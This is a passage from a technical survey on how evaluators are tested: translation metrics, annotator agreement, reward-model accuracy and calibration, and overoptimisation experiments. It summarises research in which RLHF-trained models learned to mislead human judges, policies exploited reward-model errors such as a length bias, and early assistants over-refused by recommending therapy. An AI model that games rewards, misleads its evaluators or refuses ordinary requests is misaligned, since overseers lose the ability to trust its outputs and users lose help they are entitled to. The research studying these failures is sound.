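The human translations had much better MQM ratings than the machine output, so adding them widened the range of quality. If the metrics' errors had stayed the same size, this should have raised the correlations. The correlations fell instead, which is evidence that these metrics made larger errors on the best translations and usually scored them too low. The cause may be unfamiliar wording rather than high quality itself, since many of the metrics reward similarity to a reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance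 in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) suggests that people who rate against a reference may make the same mistake.

Shared errors of this kind can make an evaluator look more accurate than it is. Suppose the evaluator's errors and the raters' errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how strongly the evaluator's scores correlate with true quality, with ratings whose errors are unrelated to the evaluator's, and with ratings whose errors have a 0.5 correlation with the evaluator's.

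| Standard deviation of true quality | True quality | Raters with unrelated errors | Raters with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Output quality varies less among strong systems, so errors the evaluator shares with human raters make up more of their measured agreement. If all the outputs were equally good, the evaluator would still correlate with the biased raters at 0.50.

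### Agreement between annotators

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how well human raters agree with one another and whether language models agree with them equally well. The study used MQM ratings from the 2023 WMT contest, a private set of MQM ratings covering 70 language pairs, and Error Span Annotation (ESA) ratings from the 2025 contest. ESA combines error marking with a score from 0 to 100.

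Their main measure was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same segment, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement between people fell below this threshold for nearly all language pairs under both schemes, although the paper concedes that the threshold may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.

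Like reliability, alpha falls when the translations become more alike. If the observed disagreement (D_o) stays at 8 while the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) falls from 20 to 10, alpha drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Similar coefficients for categorical ratings fall when most answers are in one category. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave the same answer to a two-way question on 84% of items, yet their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses how such imbalance affects estimates of reliability and recommends reporting confidence intervals.

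Agreement varied widely by language and type of text:

- Under MQM, people agreed less on translations between two languages other than English than on translations into or out of English. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, their alpha was near zero or negative.
- Under ESA, English to Maasai had remarkably low agreement among all annotators, human or machine. Agreement also varied a great deal between news, social media and literary text within the same language pair.
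- For English to Egyptian Arabic, agreement between people exceeded 0.90. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and people consistently scored these at zero. The language models gave them high scores, although their instructions said to give zero for the wrong variety.

People had particular trouble agreeing on the details that separate good translations. On the 2023 data, the F1 between two people's marks was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. On the 70 language pairs, it was lower for major errors (0.20) than for minor ones (0.27), so small mistakes are not always harder to agree on. Agreement on which segments had no errors was lower still, with an F1 of only 0.10 on the 2023 data and 0.18 on the 70 language pairs. Most segments were whole paragraphs, in which somebody can nearly always find a small fault.

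The F1 for error-free segments was 0.47 under ESA. A simpler scheme may help, but the texts, languages and annotators also differed, so the study does not isolate the scheme's effect.

Almaghout and colleagues then replaced one human annotator with a language model and recalculated alpha. The table counts the cases in which agreement rose or fell significantly. The MQM columns cover the 70 language pairs, and the ESA columns cover 44 combinations of language pair and type of text.

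| Model | MQM: higher | MQM: no clear difference | MQM: lower | ESA: higher | ESA: no clear difference | ESA: lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 34 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 42 | 18 | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 12 | 55 | 3 | 13 | 28 |

Under MQM, three of the four models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator in about half the language pairs or more. This does not show that the models and the annotator were equally good, because each language pair had only 50 to 200 segments, too few to detect a modest difference, and the researchers did not test for equivalence. Twenty of Gemini's 25 better results came from language pairs without English, where people agreed least.

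The models were relatively weak on minor errors. On the 2023 data, two people agreed on these with an F1 of 0.33, while no model's agreement with a person exceeded 0.17. All four models had instructions but no examples, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, ran with reasoning switched off. The newer models that matched a Russian linguist in finding errors had two carefully chosen examples.

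### Human agreement as a ceiling

A perfect evaluator would agree with each of two human annotators more than they agree with each other, because both annotators' scores contain errors and its scores contain none. The limit on a program's agreement with people is therefore higher than the agreement between people, though researchers sometimes treat the two as equal. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, proposed agreement between people as an approximate upper bound for programs that judge whether a tweet is positive or negative.

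If annotators' errors are random, independent and equally large, and alpha between two annotators is ρ, a perfect evaluator would reach an alpha of 2ρ / (1 + ρ) with either of them. Its correlation with either annotator would be the square root of ρ, by the reliability formula. Comparing the evaluator with the average of three annotators' ratings raises this limit.

| Alpha between two annotators | Perfect evaluator's alpha with one annotator | Its correlation with one annotator | Its correlation with the average of three |
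|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

If agreement between human raters is only 0.50, even a perfect evaluator would barely reach the usual threshold for agreement with a single rater. An evaluator that agrees with a rater more than raters agree with each other may simply be more consistent than a single rater. This could explain many of the models' better results on language pairs where human agreement was low.

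These limits apply to scores for single segments. A system's average over a thousand segments contains far less random error, so the ceiling for ranking systems can be close to 1. Researchers can estimate the random error from the double annotation in the 2025 contest, but they can't detect a bias that both annotators share, because it doesn't make their ratings differ.

An evaluator can also exceed the ceiling by imitating the raters' errors. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that programs that detect abnormal recordings of brain activity did better on one dataset than the usual agreement between experts would seem to allow. It explains that a program can learn to reproduce the judgment of the particular team that labelled the data. A translation metric could do the same with one group of annotators, and its correlation with that group would then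 overstate its accuracy.

### Errors in preference data

Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, so random and systematic errors affect them differently. Suppose that 90% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model should score A higher than B by 2.2. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, only 74% of them favor A and the difference shrinks to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

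Suppose that b is wrong but so persuasive that only 35% of raters choose a. The reward model learns to score b 0.62 higher than a, and more labels only make this estimate more precise. A test with new labels from the same kind of rater would count this ranking as correct 65% of the time.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of error in two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers compared judgments of the model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

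For the reading task, one policy was trained with a reward model made for that task and another with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, the policy was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests. All figures are percentages.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs that people approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
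| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Human evaluators approved the models' outputs more often after training, but the outputs were barely more correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort does not explain the higher approval. One faulty program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

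On the reading task, the errors after training were systematic. If each wrong answer has a 41% chance of fooling a reader, a majority vote of three independent readers would approve 37% of wrong answers, so adding readers helps. If the chance is 65%, the vote would approve 72%, and adding readers lets more wrong answers through.

The programming task also shows that agreement with people can be misleading. The flawed reward, based on two simple tests, correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people. True correctness correlated with people's judgments at only 0.49. Evaluators are usually checked by their agreement with people, so the flawed reward would look better than an evaluator that was always right. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less.

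Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiment. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

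The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for reasoning. The reward still rose, and this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. With the newer language model but the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The change of language model may therefore explain part of the difference.

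In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers defended their design by arguing that many companies also cut long inputs and that real raters have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this describes ordinary RLHF, and the original paper had not mentioned either restriction.

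The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the programming result. The original measurements are therefore still good evidence that people can misjudge persuasive outputs in a consistent direction. They are poor evidence of how often standard RLHF produces such outputs. The answers in the study had also become more convincing without becoming better, so the measurements do not show that people judge better answers less accurately.

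## Reward model accuracy on the policy's own outputs

A reward model's accuracy on old preference data does not show how well it judges answers from the policy it is training. To measure this on-policy accuracy, researchers also need people, a stronger reward model or an answer key to provide an independent judgment of the policy's answers. They can collect these answers before, during or after training.

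### Rising scores in Anthropic's early assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with it, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these choices, leaving out pairs where workers had expressed only the weakest preference.

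A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its scores match how often people prefer one reply to another. For example, if one reply scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time. On held-out data, reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both tasks were slightly underconfident.

However, accuracy fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: sophisticated replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few very good replies (a form of distribution shift), and two replies with high scores tend to have similar scores (range restriction).

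The paper does not separate the three, but a calibration check could. A calibrated reward model should be right 77% of the time when two replies differ by 1.2 points, and 65% of the time when they differ by 0.6 points. If score differences shrink by that much among high-scoring pairs, that alone would explain the drop in accuracy. Only an accuracy below what the score differences imply would show that the reward model makes larger errors on these replies.

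Bai and colleagues state that their reward models become less calibrated at high scores, and they blame a lack of training data in that range. But the calibration plot they cite groups pairs by the difference between the two scores, so it does not show what happens when both scores are high. Their other evidence is an experiment in which two reward models, trained on different halves of the data, came to disagree as the policy's score rose.

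The clearest accuracy figures are for the final reward model, which was trained on all the data. The researchers tested it on held-out comparisons from three sources, treating the crowdworkers' choices as correct.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), chosen by an earlier reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
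| Policies at various stages of RLHF | 22,000 | 67% |

Accuracy fell from the first row to the last even as the replies improved, at least by this reward model's own scores. Unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the reason, because the reward model had trained on replies from all three sources. A shortage of examples does not explain the first drop either, since the best-of-16 replies supplied more helpfulness comparisons than the starting policy did.

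Smaller gaps in quality between paired replies could easily explain the fall from 74% to 67%. By the accuracy formula for pairs, the typical gap would have to shrink by only about a third. The crowdworkers may also have found better replies harder to compare. A fall in their own accuracy from 84% to 74% would lower the reward model's agreement with them from 74% to 67%, if the model were right on 85% of pairs in every row and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. The workers' choices were noisy, as they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

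### Predicted and actual preferences

Anthropic also had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy saved at different points in RLHF training. The researchers used the crowdworkers' choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A 174-point Elo lead corresponds to a 1-point lead in reward and a 73% win rate. The policies improved during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

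A substantial part of the overestimate came from a difference between the conversations used in training and those in the crowdworkers' tests. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation between a person and other models. In the tests, the policies being compared wrote the replies throughout the conversation. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the workers' own conversations, its predictions came closer to the workers' choices. A developer who looked only at the training curve would have attributed the whole overestimate to the reward model's judgment of the new replies.

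Adding differences in reward may also exaggerate large gains. If policy C scores 2 points higher than B and B scores 2 points higher than A, C should beat B 88% of the time, and B should beat A equally often. The 4-point total implies that C beats A 98% of the time, which may be too high even if both smaller differences are well calibrated.

The rest of the overestimate is better evidence than the accuracy figures that the reward model makes larger errors, because range restriction would not raise the scores. Noise may still have contributed, since the measured win rate moves towards 50% when workers choose more randomly between good replies.

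### Collecting new comparisons

Bai and colleagues responded to the shortage of good replies by collecting more. About once a week for five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. RLHF tends to make replies less varied, so they used several versions of the policy at once.

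To check that the benefit did not come just from having more data, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings. One used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the starting policy, and the other used one fitted to the same number of comparisons, split equally among the three sources in the table. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This shows that the newer replies made better training data, although the researchers did not report how accurately the two reward models judged each policy's output.

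In the harmlessness task, the workers always chose the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on and the data contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. With so few good examples, a policy could get a very high score just by refusing. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the scores in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were within the usual range.

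### Answers from the policy and from other models

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide data on how much unfamiliar text lowers a reward model's accuracy. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection with answers by many language models. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model they had first trained to follow instructions. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied every label in place of human judges.

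The experiment compared five reward models trained on the same prompts. One was trained only on the UltraFeedback answers, one only on pairs of the policy's answers, and three on mixtures of the two. Each model's accuracy was then measured on 500 prompts, using ten answers per prompt from the policy (on-policy) and the UltraFeedback answers (off-policy).

| Training pairs written by the policy | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
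|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76.2% of those but only 58.7% of the policy's, which shows that accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. Both figures were measured with the initial policy, before any reinforcement learning, so they do not show that accuracy drifts as a policy changes.

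A small model like Pythia-2.8B probably writes worse answers than most of the models in UltraFeedback. If so, this reward model lost accuracy on weaker text, which suggests that unfamiliar outputs can reduce a reward model's accuracy even when they are no better than the ones it was trained on.

The design also divides the loss into two parts. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers reached 66.0% on new ones, 7.3 points better than the one trained on UltraFeedback, and distribution shift can account for that difference. The other 10.2 points of the original gap remain even with suitable training data, most likely because two samples from one small model are closer in quality than answers from two different models. Noisy labels can't explain the remaining gap, because ArmoRM always gives the same answer the same score.

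Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the smaller Pythia-1B. In one repeat, they first trained the policy on UltraFeedback answers, and in another they replaced the ArmoRM reward model with GRM-Gemma-2-2B. The last column of the table gives the share of the loss that disappears when the reward model trains on the policy's answers.

| Policy and source of the labels | Trained and tested on other models' answers | Trained on other models' answers, tested on the policy's | Trained and tested on the policy's answers | Share of the loss recovered |
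|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, ArmoRM | 76.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% | 42% |
| Pythia-1B, ArmoRM | 74.6% | 55.3% | 66.2% | 56% |
| Pythia-1B trained on UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 75.4% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 72% |
| Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 71.6% | 57.8% | 67.8% | 72% |

In these experiments, distribution shift and closer pairs both contribute substantially to the lower accuracy. The third row is a little surprising, because a policy trained to imitate UltraFeedback answers should write text more like them, yet the reward model trained on UltraFeedback got only 56.7% of that policy's pairs right.

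The labels in these experiments come from another reward model, ArmoRM, so accuracy here measures only how well the reward model predicts ArmoRM's choices, including any mistakes. The researchers also did not measure accuracy again after training the policy, when its answers would have moved towards whatever the reward model scored highly.

### Accuracy and the speed of learning

The main argument of Razin and colleagues is that accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model trains a policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. They therefore examine reward variance, which for a given prompt x is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers, y and y′, sampled from the policy:

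reward variance = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

A simple case shows why it matters. Suppose that a policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and has one adjustable weight per answer. Reinforcement learning changes each weight in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

If the rewards are 1 and 0, the weight of the better answer changes in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If they are 0.51 and 0.50, it changes in proportion to 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the policy learns a hundred times more slowly from the second.

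The paper proves that, for language models in general, raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the one used for training.

A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model can give nearly equal rewards to all the answers the policy is likely to write, which can make learning arbitrarily slow. The inaccurate model can give a very high reward to one good answer and rank nearly all the others in the wrong order, and the policy still quickly learns to write the good answer. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate weight for every possible answer, and exact calculation of each update. It uses extreme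 reward models to show what can happen.

The researchers made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept the answers in the same order, but the policy could learn very little from those prompts. The true reward rose much more slowly than it did with several less accurate reward models.

For roughly the first full pass through the training prompts, one of the imperfect reward models even trained the policy better than ArmoRM, whose scores defined success. The researchers had scaled each reward model so that its rewards had a total variance of 1 over all prompts and answers. For ArmoRM, only 0.26 of this variance lay between answers to the same prompt, compared with 0.63 for the reward model trained on the policy's own answers. The rest lay between prompts, and a policy cannot learn from that because it does not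 choose its prompts. The relation between variance and learning persisted when the researchers instead gave all the reward models the same average variance within prompts, so scale is not the whole explanation.

As training continued, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer a policy trains. Best-of-n selection also depends on accuracy, because only the order of the answers affects the choice. The paper shows that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection.

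The next table gives the Pearson correlation between several properties of the reward models and the gain in true reward early in training, after half a pass through the prompts. The last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
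| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B trained on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, other source of labels | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

The strong result for variance in the first row did not recur in the other three. Each correlation is based on a handful of reward models, including the one built to be perfectly accurate and slow, which by itself lowers the correlations with accuracy. On-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the five ordinary reward models in the first experiment identically, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two made the difference. Razin and colleagues conclude that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy train policies poorly and tend to lower true reward.

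*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends this criticism of accuracy. The usual measures treat every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, but errors differ in how they affect training. For example, an error on an answer that the policy almost never writes will have little effect unless training makes that answer more likely. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not reflect these differences because it gives every pair the same weight.

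### A reward checked throughout training

Researchers can check every reward during training without asking people if they use mathematics problems with known answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) of FuturixAI used such problems to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. At each of 100 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers in total. A program compared each final answer with the answer key, but these checks did not affect training.

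The reward came from a 27-billion-parameter language model adapted to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. The researchers asked it whether the final answer was correct, without showing it the answer key, and averaged its probability over both orders of the options to remove any preference for the first one. They adjusted the probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 answers from four other models, and kept these parameters fixed during training. In a second run, the reward came from the same language model without the adaptation, and the researchers read its probabilities directly from the option letters.

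The calibration error was 0.074 for the adapted model and 0.141 for the ordinary one. To calculate it, the answers were sorted into ten groups by predicted probability. The error is the average difference between each group's mean prediction and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size.

Both errors are averages over the whole run, so they cannot show whether calibration changed. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tracked the difference between the average reward and the policy's true accuracy, which stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps with the adapted model. The average reward was consistently a little too low, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to get rewards for wrong answers. However, the difference would also stay flat if wrong answers gained reward while right answers lost an equal amount.

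In a shorter run, the researchers trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward also gave partial credit for correct steps. The probabilities were now too high, averaging 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that the model judged correct stayed at 9 to 10% throughout, so this overconfidence did not come from the policy learning to exploit the reward.

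Differences in the share of correct answers could explain errors in both directions. In the data used to adjust the probabilities, 36% of the answers were correct. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as in those data, Bayes' rule implies that an answer with a 50% chance of being correct there would have an 81% chance in a set where 70% are correct, and a 27% chance in a set where 17% are. The same reward model would be underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones, even if it distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well on both.

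The reward model was worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in the run on hard problems. A random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one with probability 0.89, compared with 0.956 in the main run. Like the pooled correlations for translation metrics, these figures partly reflect how well the model recognises easy problems. A more relevant test for this kind of training compares the eight answers to a single problem. When only one of the eight was correct, the adapted model scored it highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary model and 12.5% for guessing.

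Agnihotri and Kapoor write that nobody had previously measured whether a reward stays calibrated on a policy's own changing answers. Anthropic's comparison of predicted and actual preferences in 2022 was a measurement of this kind, with human judgments, and it found a large overestimate. The two results are compatible, because the conditions differ in several ways that should make the newer test easier:

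- A mathematical answer is right or wrong, while a helpful reply can always be made more persuasive without being made better.
- The model that supplied the reward had about 16 times as many parameters as the policy, so it could probably solve many of the problems that defeated the policy.
- The policy changed only modestly. Its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and 100 steps of 32 problems did not cover the 5,584 training problems even once.

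The researchers acknowledge that they used one policy, one subject and one run per reward. They also developed the reward model themselves. Their results are evidence that training does not necessarily make a reward model less reliable, at least over a short run with a strong judge. The results do not show what would happen over thousands of steps or with questions that have no answer key.

Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy either. The policy trained with the adapted reward model scored 1.3 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained with the ordinary model, which reached 75.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.5 to 3.1 points) includes zero. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so there was no difference in correctness for either reward model to detect.

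### Benchmarks as predictors of training

Few developers can afford to train a policy with every reward model they consider, so most rely on benchmarks, which test accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether theory or experiment supports using this accuracy to predict how well a policy will perform. The experiments with Pythia give one reason for doubt, because the reward model with the highest off-policy accuracy of the five had the lowest on-policy accuracy.

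In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies with different reward models and had people compare the policies on a large crowdsourcing platform. They used the results to find which of 12 measures, taken across 12 domains, best predicts success in RLHF. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines human preferences with questions that have a verifiable answer. Judging the trained policy is the right test for a developer, but it cannot show whether a poor result came from low accuracy at the start, a loss of accuracy during training or slow learning.

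RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) is another widely used benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) lists it among studies that often link accuracy to later performance only indirectly, for example through question-answering tests or a language model's overall judgment. The paper instead compares benchmark accuracy with results from best-of-n selection and PPO training, and reports a much closer relation for its own benchmark than for others. That benchmark tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, so its advantage may not extend to ordinary training.

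Two good benchmarks can also rank the same reward models differently. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their adapted model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| Benchmark | Adapted model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, questions with verifiable answers | 73.5% | 66.8% |
| JudgeBench | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| RM-Bench | 89.1% | 95.1% |
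| RewardBench 2 | 85.2% | 89.4% |

The adapted model did better at judging whether an answer is correct, and the conventional model did better on preference pairs like those it had trained on. The researchers did not train a policy with the conventional reward model, so it is unclear which benchmarks would have predicted the outcome.

The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several small language models with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No single reward model produced the largest gain in true reward for every policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but true reward did not rise correspondingly. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies cannot predict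 such differences. A developer can instead measure accuracy and reward variance before training, using the policy's answers to a few hundred prompts.

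## Experiments that optimise against an evaluator

Most of the tests described so far checked an evaluator on outputs that already existed. Researchers can also keep the evaluator fixed, optimise a generator to score higher on it, and use a separate measure of quality to check whether the outputs improve. If true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising, they call this overoptimisation.

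Range restriction cannot raise an average score above what the outputs deserve, so overoptimisation shows that the evaluator's errors have grown. It does not show whether they grew because the outputs were better or because the outputs were chosen for their scores.

### A frozen reward model in Atari games

An Atari game's score can serve as the measure of true quality. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine games without showing them the score. Their reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long, and they added new comparisons as the agent's play changed. In most runs, a program rather than a person made the comparisons, using the game score.

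They then froze the finished reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from the model rose over time while its real game score plummeted, as shown in a graph that Leike and colleagues reprinted.

The reward model had learned from the first agent's play at every stage of training. But the new agent could reach situations the first had never been in, and the reward model received no new comparisons to correct its errors there. It ended up overrating bad play, so in this case the unfamiliar behaviour was also of lower quality. A single graph shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. Leike and colleagues also cite studies in which agents successfully learned games and simulated movements using a learned reward.

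### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran a similar test with people as the judges. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to the choices of paid labellers. For this test, they trained a series of policies against an early version of the reward model and used the KL penalty to vary the strength of training. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the post authors' own.

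People liked the summaries more after light training but less after stronger training, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences. This result compares whole policies, so it does not show how often the reward model would pick the better of two summaries from the same policy.

One known error in the study's later reward models is a preference for longer summaries. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest of these models preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). When the edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred it 62.6% of the time and people 76.4%. A policy can exploit this error by writing longer summaries. Still, people preferred the best policy's summaries to the original authors' own about 65%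 of the time after the researchers controlled for length, so most of the improvement was real.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, a metric that counts overlap with a reference summary. When they used it to choose the best of several summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model. In a comparison that did not involve selection by ROUGE, the metric agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained without human feedback. On pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, whose summaries were better, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

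A smaller quality gap between the paired summaries is unlikely to explain that drop by itself. By the accuracy formula for pairs, halving the gap would lower accuracy only from 57% to 53.5%. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the same kind of pairs, so people's choices on them were far from random. ROUGE probably made larger errors on the better summaries. People preferred those summaries to the references, so similarity to a reference may no longer have been a sign of quality.

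### A large reward model as the judge

Tracing such a curve precisely would take more human judgments than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. For each pair of answers written by the starting policy, they labelled the one this model scored higher as the preferred answer. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

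They optimised in two ways, by choosing the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning with PPO. They measured how far each method had moved the outputs by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated d from n alone, using natural logarithms:

d = √(log n − (n − 1) / n)

For n = 16 this gives 1.35, and for n = 60,000, the largest value they tried, it gives 3.16. The true reward followed a different formula for each method:

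best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The true reward starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the large model's scores. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain in true reward per unit of distance. If β were zero, the true reward would rise in a straight line. A positive β makes each further step add less, until further steps reduce the true reward. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β).

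In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the average gain per unit of distance at d = 1, where log d is zero. Because log d grows more slowly than d, this average declines more gradually than it would with d in place of log d. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. The formula cannot hold very near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The table gives a best-of-n example with invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The example also assumes that the small reward model's own score rises by 1.2 per unit of distance.

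| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Small reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.53 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the first 16 answers. With reinforcement learning and invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the true reward would peak at 0.90 when d is about 4.5 and return to zero when d is about 12.

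Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the small reward models' own scores, which rose roughly in line with d.

#### What changed the curves

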